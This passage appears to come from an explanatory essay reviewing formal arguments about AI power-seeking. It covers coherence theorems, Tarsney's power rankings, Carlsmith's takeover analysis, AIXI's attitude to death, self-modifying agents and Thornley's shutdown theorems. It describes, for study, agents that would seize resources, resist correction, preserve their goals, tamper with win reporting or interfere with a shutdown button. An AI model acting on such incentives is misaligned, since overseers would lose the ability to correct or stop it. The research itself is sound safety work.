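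If the machine becomes capable enough for the takeover to work 98 percent of the time, its chance of finishing that way is 97 percent. Taking over the data center rather than renting then does promote the goal, under the same definition of promotion. Sharadin has shown that the dangerous conclusion doesn't follow from the word "promote" alone, but comparing actions in pairs doesn't rule that conclusion out or establish how often an agent's best option will be dangerous.

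On the fit-based account, neither renting computers nor seizing them promotes the goal, because neither calculates a single digit. The account describes useful means poorly in general, since it also implies that buying a train ticket doesn't promote someone's goal of being in Paris. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with a probability-based account, and then the comparison in the table applies again.

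### Will capable agents maximize expected utility?

An expected-utility agent already compares each option with all the others, so Gallow and Tarsney don't need a separate account of promotion. They do need to assume that capable agents maximize expected utility. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI would care that this way of describing decisions is popular in textbooks. The usual answer extends Omohundro's point about the traveler who goes in circles. It starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

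- *Completeness*: given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

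The next step in the argument is that an agent that violates any of these conditions would accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Capable agents won't let this happen, so they will maximize expected utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved the middle step and goes through the theorems people usually cite for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation. The complete class theorem shows that certain agents must maximize expected utility to avoid being outdone by another strategy, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

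Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If you still can't decide, you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. Such a gap seems to make you exploitable, since you might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

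But you can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, you keep the album instead of trading it for the egg. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you don't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

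A critic responded with a short theorem of the kind Thornley had said didn't exist. If an agent has a definite price for every swap between two worlds, and no series of swaps can take money from it, then its preferences can't go in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that its conclusion is much weaker than expected-utility maximization, and the critic acknowledged that assuming definite prices already assumes completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

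According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most extensive defense of the claim is a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson. The book argues for completeness on the grounds that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited, and then uses completeness to argue for the other conditions. If Thornley's policy protects agents with preferential gaps from exploitation, this argument for completeness fails, and the later arguments can't rely on it.

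*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) also rejects the argument, partly for other reasons. Nobody has found a way to exploit every agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some disaster, but this doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will make themselves completely immune to exploitation. Many company boards do well even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. As with Bostrom's clever bookmaker, immunity helps only if someone is there to exploit the flaw, and that person could often lie or make threats instead. Immunity can also be impractical, because for many utility functions, working out the best choice in every situation would take too much computing. Bales concludes that pressure to be competent may push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility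 without making them do it exactly.

Showing that an agent maximizes expected utility would tell us little by itself about what the agent will do. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can represent this agent as maximizing expected utility if we say that it values an apple more at the end than at the beginning. Any behavior fits some utility function, just as any policy is optimal for some reward function, so a prediction also needs an assumption about which utility functions are likely, such as Gallow's random draw.

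An agent that only approximately maximizes expected utility would probably still be biased towards having more choices. Preferential gaps are a more serious problem. Suppose Sia plays "Take or Wait?" with five prizes and has a preferential gap between every pair of them. Neither taking the first prize at once nor waiting goes against her preferences, so the 80 percent figure no longer applies. We would need to know how she chooses when she has no preference.

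## Why power cannot rank every pair of situations

Gallow's results depend on the distribution that Sia's desires come from, and her bias towards certainty reverses if she values only a few worlds. Tarsney looks for predictions about power that hold for a wide class of distributions. He finds some for pairs of situations where one offers everything the other does and more, but proves that no ranking of situations can support such predictions for every pair.

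### Situations as sets of lotteries

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a *decision tree*. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. The tree has finitely many points, and every path ends in one of a finite list of at least three outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow results in a *lottery*, a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent can also choose between plans at random, so it can get any mixture of their lotteries.

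For example, suppose the outcomes are A, B and C, and the agent can either get A for certain or flip a coin between A and B. By randomizing between these two options, it can give A any probability from 50 to 100 percent. An expected-utility agent values the situation at the expected utility of the best lottery in this set, which is 0.5 if A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The set of lotteries plays the same role as the set of visit distributions in Turner and colleagues' theorems.

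Tarsney's *random agent* maximizes expected utility and picks at random when options tie. Its utilities lie between 0 and 1 and come from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetry*: all the goals in an orbit are equally likely.
- *Regularity*: every range of possible utilities has some probability, so the distribution rules out no kind of goal.
- *Non-uniformity*: the agent has probability zero of valuing every outcome equally.

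Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

Suppose the agent must choose between two situations, and some ranking places one above the other. The ranking is *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher situation as the lower one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

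### When one situation contains another

Under Tarsney's simplest notion of power, *inclusion*, one situation gives an agent more power than another if the agent can produce all the same lotteries from it and at least one more. Suppose situation Y gives A, B and C a one-third chance each and offers no choice. Situation X lets the agent keep those chances or move ten percentage points from B to A. An agent that prefers A to B will choose X. An agent that prefers B to A has no use for the extra option, so it picks between X and Y at random. If the agent never values A and B equally, it chooses X 75 percent of the time.

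Proposition 1 is that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent in the larger situation can copy whatever it would have done in the smaller one, so it never does worse. For each lottery available only in the larger situation, some goal also ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set, because the smaller set contains all its own mixtures. Small changes to that goal don't alter the preference, so regularity gives the agent some chance of having such a goal.

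*Interiority* is more demanding. The larger situation must contain every lottery in the smaller one and, starting from any of those lotteries, let the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose situation Z lets the agent raise any one outcome to 40 percent and lower the other two to 30. Whichever outcome the agent prefers, it can do better in Z than in Y. Proposition 2 is that interiority is absolutely convergent, since only an agent that valued all the outcomes equally would gain nothing from being able to shift probability this way.

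Tarsney shows that an agent will also accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach a situation with more of this kind of power, if that chance is small enough. Suppose the best outcome in the example is worth 1, the worst 0 and the other 0.5. Y is then worth 0.5 and Z is worth 0.55, so the agent would accept up to a 9 percent risk of the worst outcome to get Z instead of Y. The limit is about 17 percent for an agent that values only one outcome, and about 5 percent for one that likes two outcomes equally and dislikes the third. We therefore learn something from the result about what agents would give up for this kind of power, even though such power is close to being useful by definition, as Gallow remarked of a similar notion.

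Few real choices fit either definition. Tarsney acknowledges that most, if not all, involve trade-offs. In the earlier career example, someone at trade school can still reach three careers and someone at college only two. If only the career matters, trade school gives more power because its careers include both of college's. A random agent then goes to trade school first two-thirds of the time, because it goes whenever its best career requires trade school and half the time when either route leads to that career. But if losing time matters even slightly, starting a career late is a different outcome from starting the same career on time. Neither school's outcomes then include all of the other's, and two-thirds of agents go straight to college.

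Gallow points out other disadvantages of having more options. A longer menu takes more time to consider, and having more options than other people can lead to resentment and competition. If these disadvantages count as part of the outcomes, the longer menu no longer includes everything on the shorter one.

### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney applies these two definitions to survival, information and resources, though each case takes some idealization.

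An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. Tarsney supposes that if the agent had survived, it could have produced the same lottery by doing nothing. The lotteries available to it if it survives would then include the one it has if it dies. But a machine that does nothing still uses electricity and takes up space, and its owners may treat it differently from a broken one. If any outcome is defined partly by whether the machine is running, doing nothing won't produce the same lottery. Tarsney thinks that survival will usually satisfy interiority as well. For that to hold, every outcome on the list must have some chance of happening without the agent, because the agent can't lower a probability that is already zero.

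Information expands an agent's options because the agent can always ignore it. Suppose one of two buttons brings about A and the other B, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Without looking at the wiring, it can only produce a 50–50 lottery between A and B. If it looks, it can have A for certain, B for certain, or the old 50–50 lottery by pressing a button at random. A closely related theorem, published by I. J. Good in 1966, shows that free information never has negative expected value for an expected-utility agent. The argument assumes that looking uses no resources and changes nothing else.

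Tarsney regards his case for resources as weaker. Money, energy and computing power would satisfy interiority if they improved the agent's chances of achieving every aim it might have. But more money doesn't improve the chances of Sharadin's customer who wants a stick of gum. More money would satisfy inclusion if the customer could leave it unspent and everything else turned out as before.

### Comparing different outcomes

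Inclusion can't compare a choice between A and B with the certainty of C, because neither set of options contains the other. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), which compares people's freedom of choice under different rules for making collective decisions, has the same problem and instead counts the options on each menu, which ranks every pair. If each option leads to one certain outcome, counting also predicts a random agent's behavior. The agent is more likely to choose the situation that offers more outcomes, for the same reason that most goals favored survival in Pac-Man.

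Counting is less help when options have uncertain results. For these cases, Tarsney defines *permuted inclusion*. One situation gives more power than another if relabeling the outcomes turns all the lotteries in the less powerful situation into lotteries in the more powerful one, which must also contain something extra. Proposition 3 is that permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent. Tarsney shows why it isn't strictly convergent with a choice between going up and going down. The first two rows below are his, and the third changes what happens after going down:

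| Choice | Chances of A, B and C, in twelfths |
|---|---|
| Up | 6, 4, 2 |
| Down | 4, 6, 2 or 2, 8, 2 |
| Down, with more room | 6, 5, 1 or 3, 8, 1 or 3, 5, 4 |

Going down gives more power because it offers two lotteries, one of which is the lottery for going up with A and B exchanged. But C has the same chance in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers A or B. It goes up if it prefers A and down if it prefers B. By symmetry, the two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up, despite the extra lottery.

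*Permuted interiority* requires room around the relabeled lotteries in every direction. The last row meets this condition because the agent can move in any direction from the equal mixture of its three lotteries, which is 4, 6, 2. An agent that ranks A first, B second and C third now goes down too, since it prefers 6, 5, 1 to 6, 4, 2. In every orbit with three different values, going down is better for at least four of the six goals. An agent that ranks A first, C second and B third still goes up.

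Permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Proposition 4). The proof uses agents that are indifferent between the less powerful situation and its relabeled copy. In the example, these agents value A and B equally. The extra room makes them strictly prefer the more powerful situation, and agents with nearly the same goals also prefer it, so the convergence is strict.

Both propositions need a restriction that Tarsney leaves out. He allows any relabeling, and argues that by symmetry a random agent is equally likely to prefer a situation or its relabeled copy. This is true if the relabeling exchanges outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues require in their theorems. It can fail if the relabeling moves three outcomes around in a circle, as in these gambles:

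| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Gamble 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Gamble 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Each gamble is a relabeled copy of the others, so all three should give equal power, and a random agent should be as likely to choose Gamble 1 as Gamble 2. But an agent that values only one outcome, equally likely to be A, B or C, chooses Gamble 2 two-thirds of the time, because it prefers Gamble 2 if it values B or C. Regularity requires adding a small chance of every other kind of goal, but this barely changes the result. Tarsney's proofs do work for relabelings that swap outcomes in pairs, such as the swap of A and B above.

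### Ruling out one outcome or raising another

All four notions leave many pairs of situations unranked. Proposition 5 shows that no cleverer definition can fill every gap. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control, and it works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four outcomes, the agent can choose between these:

- *Veto*: it picks one outcome to rule out, and the other three each have a chance of 1/3.
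- *Boost*: it picks one outcome to raise to 1/2, and the other three each have a chance of 1/6.

| What the agent values | Best result with Veto | Best result with Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome chooses Veto to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome chooses Boost to make it more likely.

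Now suppose the agent has a 99 percent chance of being hard to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the one it values. Otherwise, its four utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and the agent chooses Boost about 99.5 percent of the time. If the agent instead has a 99 percent chance of being easy to please, it chooses Veto about 99.5 percent of the time.

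A complete ranking must place Veto above Boost, below it, or level with it. The first distribution rules out the first option, the second distribution rules out the second, and both rule out the third, because weak convergence would then require the agent to choose each exactly half the time.

Changing how the ranking measures power makes no difference. One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. With four possible outcomes, Veto scores higher on sets of three, which it lets the agent make certain, while Boost scores higher on single outcomes. These differences cancel, so both options score about 0.65. The measure captures something about how much control the agent has, but we can't use it to predict which option the agent will choose.

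If an agent's utilities are scaled so that its best outcome is 1 and its worst is 0, it prefers Veto when the other two utilities add up to more than 1, and Boost when they add up to less. Rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change this preference, so all the goals in an orbit agree. Because some orbits favor Veto and others favor Boost, counting goals within orbits can't show which option more goals favor overall.

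Proposition 5 rules out a ranking that covers every pair of situations and predicts the random agent's more likely choice for every distribution that meets the three conditions. It doesn't rule out partial rankings, so inclusion and interiority still predict choices within the pairs they cover. Tarsney says some strictly convergent rankings are somewhat broader than permuted interiority. But he concludes that any notion of power based only on conceptual analysis, without information about where an agent's goals come from, will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict choice.

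### What a known distribution adds

If we know the distribution of utilities, we can work out which of any two situations the agent is more likely to prefer. When all the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent is equally likely to prefer Veto or Boost. If each outcome instead has an independent 10 percent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, the agent prefers Boost about 29 percent of the time, prefers Veto about 0.4 percent of the time, and is indifferent the rest of the time. If the chance of being worth 1 is 90 percent, the agent prefers Veto about 29 percent of the time and Boost about 0.4 percent.

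Even then, it may be impossible to sum up power in a single number. An agent that values one outcome, picked at random, prefers Gamble 2 to Gamble 1 two-thirds of the time. It also prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 1 to Gamble 3, each two-thirds of the time. No score can match all three preferences, because Gamble 2 would have to score higher than Gamble 1, Gamble 3 higher than Gamble 2, and Gamble 1 higher than Gamble 3.

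POWER gives every state a number once we specify a distribution of reward functions, but as the careers example showed, the option with more POWER can be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues also use this example to prove that an action can lead to more POWER for most distributions, by their definition of "most", without tending to be optimal for most of them, because the action can still be a detour.

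In practice, it is hard to know which distribution to use. Tarsney's three conditions describe someone who doesn't know an agent's goals, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses Ben Garfinkel's comparison with cars. Most arrangements of car parts don form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work, because its makers chose the arrangement. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motivations well enough for the comparison to hold.

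### Absolute and near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could produce every possible lottery, so no other situation can be better for any goal. Absolute power therefore ranks, by inclusion, above every situation that offers only some of those lotteries.

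No real agent is likely to have this much control. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. For example, an agent might be able to pick any of four outcomes and give it a 95 percent chance, with the remaining 5 percent split evenly among the other three.

| What the agent values | Near-absolute power | Veto | Boost |
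|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Near-absolute power is better than Boost for both agents. It is slightly worse than Veto for the easy-to-please agent, which can get everything it wants by ruling out the one outcome it dislikes. If nearly all agents were this easy to please, most would still choose Veto. But if the utilities are independent and uniform, about 99.9 percent of agents prefer near-absolute power to Veto. The distribution of utilities therefore still affects how close to absolute the power must be to predict confidently that an agent will choose it. However, an agent that prefers Veto loses little by having near-absolute power instead.

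These comparisons assume that the agent can have the power just by choosing it. Usually it would have to try, and might fail. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and the best alternative 0.9. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. If the best alternative is worth 0.3, a chance above 30 percent is enough. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope for anything close to absolute power, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. Convergence might then be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

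In a February 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith separates the things that such an agent has to weigh. One of the examples is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it. Her decision depends on four things:

- *satisfaction*: how happy she is with her present job and salary
- *ambition*: how much she wants the money, given that she would have to live in hiding under another name
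- *inhibition*: how much she objects to lying and stealing
- *failure aversion*: how much she wants to avoid getting caught

Carlsmith argues that classic arguments about AI takeover need only a very weak form of instrumental convergence because they assume an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to worry about failure, and it can probably find a method that it isn't inhibited from using. It then needs only to see some advantage in having taken over. If takeover is difficult or only a few methods would work, we need to know much more about what the AI wants and what else it could do.

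Even an easy takeover might not give the AI everything it wants. The 2024 essay describes someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip more thoroughly, but it would keep them away from home for a month. They could reasonably stay with their family and accept a small chance that they had miscounted.

### Disliking the pursuit of power

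An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, even when the results would be good by its own standards. Tarsney's propositions don't cover this, because his agents care only about final outcomes and ignore how they reached the situations they compare. He thinks that if agents can have preferences about their own acts, no goal is absolutely convergent, since an agent could always be averse enough to whatever act the goal requires.

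Weak and strict convergence might survive. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be drawn to seeking power as to be averse to it. Suppose the results of seeking power are better by 0.1 in expected utility, and the act itself adds a random amount between −1 and 1, all equally likely. The agent then seeks power 55 percent of the time. If only results mattered, it would do so every time, so the tendency survives but is much weaker.

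This reply assumes we don't know whether an AI is more likely to be averse or attracted to seeking power, but developers who train an AI not to seek power are trying to make aversion more likely. If the act instead adds an amount between −1 and 0, the same agent seeks power only 10 percent of the time. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is a similar case.

It matters whether the agent objects to the act or to its results. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes an agent with a rule against lying, which refuses to lie now even if it foresees that this will lead it to tell five lies later. An agent that wanted to minimize its lies would tell one lie to prevent the five. Similarly, an agent that wanted as few seizures of power as possible might seize power itself to stop others from doing so, while one that refuses to seize power would not.

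Describing a refusal as a goal about outcomes would therefore lead to wrong predictions. We can still represent the agent as maximizing a utility function at each moment, but as Carlsmith notes, the function has to change over time. Each day it gives great weight to not lying that day. Tarsney assumes that an agent's utilities stay fixed and that the agent knows this, so his framework excludes such agents.

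A rule only prevents the acts it covers. An AI with a rule against lying could look for a way to gain power that involves no lies, or that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. The more routes to power it has, the more likely it is to find one the rule doesn't cover, so narrow rules are less reliable when near-absolute power is within easy reach. A rule against seeking power of any kind would leave fewer gaps, but developers may not want one because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI that runs a company has to seek some kinds of power to do its job.

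## Survival and unchanged goals in agents that face an unknown world

Tarsney's agents choose among lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, and the agents in the theorems for Markov decision processes know exactly how their world works. A real machine has to learn about its world from what it observes, and it may never learn everything. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a more general model for this situation. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, whatever it observes, often including a reward. Its *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and its policy chooses the next action from that history. The next percept can depend on anything in the history, and the agent may be unable to return to a situation it has left.

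### Why the counting proofs stop working

The proofs for finite environments exchange the rewards of states that the agent can visit. If we treat histories as states, no state ever recurs, because a history gets longer with every step. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are four histories after one step and more than a million after ten. Corollary 6.14 compares staying in one terminal state with settling elsewhere, but here there would be no states to settle in. We could exchange the values of whole histories instead, but this can make every first action equally good for a typical goal, as it did for the machine with a lamp.

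Counting goals is also harder. If there are infinitely many goals, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, they can't all be equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. Using the proportions in a long list doesn't help either, because they depend on the order of the list. If goals that favor staying on alternate with goals that favor shutdown, half the list favors staying on. If we rearrange the same goals so that two of the first kind come before each one of the second, the share is two-thirds. For infinite sets of reward functions, Thorstad mentions two repairs: limiting and rounding off the rewards so that only finitely many functions remain, or using a probability measure. Somebody still has to choose the rounding or the measure, and which goals are in the majority may depend on that choice.

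Finally, an agent chooses according to what it believes. Suppose three doors lead to three similar rooms, but the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the middle room is a trap. Someone with a map could swap the rooms and turn any plan into another, but the agent can't treat the plans as equivalent because it believes one is risky. If it doesn't know about the third door, it can choose between only two doors. A proof that relies on a symmetry in the world therefore also needs the agent's beliefs to have that symmetry.

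The best-known ideal agent for an unknown world is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and an environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a starting weight of 1/2ᴷ. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all these environments. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can prove results about it. They specify how the agent values its future and work out what it will do for every goal of a given kind, rather than counting goals.

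### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as receiving no more percepts and taking no more actions. AIXI's model of the world can represent death because some of the programs in it stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If an agent gives one percept a 70 percent chance and the only other percept a 20 percent chance, the missing 10 percent is its estimated chance of dying at that step.

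A dead agent collects nothing, so for an agent that maximizes total reward, dying has the same value as entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. Whether that is good or bad depends on the other rewards. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can either carry on at the same reward per step or die at once:

| Reward per step | Value of carrying on | Value of dying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
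| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | Carry on |
| −0.7 | −7 | 0 | Die |

The only difference between the two lines is that the programmer has subtracted 1 from every reward, which normally doesn't change what the agent does. If being off were an ordinary state with its own reward, that reward would also fall from 0 to −1, making it worth −10, and the agent would still carry on. But the agent receives no reward once it is off, so being off is still worth 0.

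Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has a value above zero (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Neither result requires a finite set of states or a distribution over goals.

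Theorem 7 doesn't imply that the agent is cautious. Suppose it can either safely get a reward of 0.3 per step or take a gamble with a 50 percent chance of immediate death and otherwise get 1 per step. It will gamble, because the gamble is worth 5 and the safe option is worth 3.

If rewards can be positive or negative, whether an agent does better by surviving depends on the best future it can get. Suppose dying is worth zero, and the agent can instead settle at once in any of four states, each with a reward that is independently as likely to be positive as negative. Dying is best only if all four rewards are negative, which has a chance of 1/16. The chance was 1/5 when shutdown had a random value of its own, like each of four alternatives. The programmer's choice of reward scale may look harmless, but it changes this chance. The chance is practically zero if all rewards are between 0 and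 1, and practically 1 if they are between −1 and 0.

An agent that doesn't know its environment also has to estimate how dangerous that environment is. Suppose it starts out thinking that its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 percent risk of death at every step, and the world is in fact the risky one. If the agent survives 20 steps, it will assign the risky world a probability of only about 11 percent, and put the risk at the next step at about 1 percent. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky world, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it actually follows approaches zero, whether or not the path is safe.

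AIXI becomes overconfident only about risks that it has taken and survived, so it can still believe that other things would kill it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent always avoids jumping off a cliff. It therefore learns nothing new about jumping and can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be a hard design problem. They caution that AIXI is incomputable, and that agents people can build may behave differently.

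### Judging the future by present or later goals

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent that can rewrite its own goal will do so. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

Suppose that it expects to earn 0.6 per step by playing well. If it rewrites its goal, it will stop caring about its moves and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard. At γ = 0.9, the total values from the next step onwards are:

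| How the agent judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have later | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each row. For an agent of the first kind, giving itself the easiest possible goal is an optimal choice (Theorem 14). It might then act only to survive and keep receiving its perfect score, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. An agent of the second kind is indifferent between changes to itself (Theorem 15), so it may damage itself by accident. An agent of the third kind makes only changes that leave its behavior just as good by its original goal, in the situations it actually encounters (Theorem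 16), though it might still rewrite its code to run faster.

Theorem 16 comes close to a general proof of one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. It holds for every utility function in the model, not just most of them. But it depends heavily on two assumptions, that the agent judges the future by its present goal and that its percepts do not depend on how it has modified itself. The second assumption excludes Bostrom's own exception, in which an agent changes its goal so that trading partners will trust it, because the agent's percepts would then depend on how the partners respond to the change itself.

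Keeping a goal can also be bad for the designers. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent of the third kind will resist correction if its designers specified its first goal wrongly. If the designers meant its goal to improve as it learned, it will have an incentive to stop the learning. The theorem doesn't prevent other kinds of cheating. The chess agent will leave its utility function alone, but it may still tamper with the program that reports who won.

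### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In their view, it requires only that an agent use suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer needs to use any means to achieve it, so there is no time at which the agent has the goal and fails to use suitable means to it.

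A critic tested the timing argument with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, so she doesn't. By the timing argument, she was not irrational on either day.

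The critic replied that her mistake comes on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue then, and she knows that this requires keeping the goal. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to give up a means one will need, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent can then fail only after it has lost the goal. The critic answered that the irrationality lies in not taking a necessary means, no matter when the resulting failure occurs.

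Other commenters thought the argument described a very short-sighted agent. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one of them also makes the agent want cakes instead. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips is indifferent, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the second action, because its later self would stop making them. One commenter identified the argument with Theorem 14. Southan replied that the paper isn't about agents that judge the future by later goals, and that it claims only that AIs wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they changed their goals, not that they will change them.

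The critics seem right about ordinary goals. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, a half-painted wall next week is a bad result by the goal she has when she decides. The argument fits better if she only wants to avoid failing at goals she still holds, because dropping a goal is then as good as achieving it. Southan also accepts that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, and finds it plausible that AIs will judge the future by their present goals. But Southan regards this as an extra assumption about what AIs are like, and it is also an assumption in Theorem 16.

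### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks when an agent will interfere with a button that shuts it down. A safe and useful agent would shut down when someone presses the button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently. Like Tarsney's, the theorems concern an agent's preferences over lotteries, but the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. The outcomes are *trajectories*, whole sequences of states and actions. The theorems therefore don't require the agent to know what world it is in, or anyone to count goals.

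In the basic case, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Suppose it believes that these choices make the chance of a press 50, 10 and 90 percent. Its choice affects only these chances, so interfering costs nothing. The First Theorem has six premises:

1. *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
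2. *Backward Induction*: it predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each action, and judges its present actions accordingly.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: it doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button.
4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
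5. *Transitivity*, as in the conditions for expected-utility maximization.
6. *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

The theorem is that such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. For example, if staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4, then preventing a press is worth 9.4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, and causing a press is worth 4.6, so the agent will try to prevent a press.

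This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two results. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack such a preference. Its premises are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. If an agent that satisfies these premises has no preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them, so if it prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

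Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, with zero to five facts discovered, and it prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because it can rank each short trajectory equal to at most one long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

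Interfering usually requires the agent to give something up, and the Third Theorem covers this case. It keeps the second theorem's three premises and adds *Pareto Indifference*, which means that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the shutdown comes. Given these premises, whenever the agent is patient, meaning that it would accept less now for enough later, it is willing to achieve less at an earlier step to avoid or cause a later shutdown.

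Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after one more step with nothing discovered. It would then give up 50 facts at the first step to keep the button unpressed for one more step, discover 101 facts, and then shut down. More patient agents would give up more, and Thornley argues that an agent without patience wouldn't be very useful.

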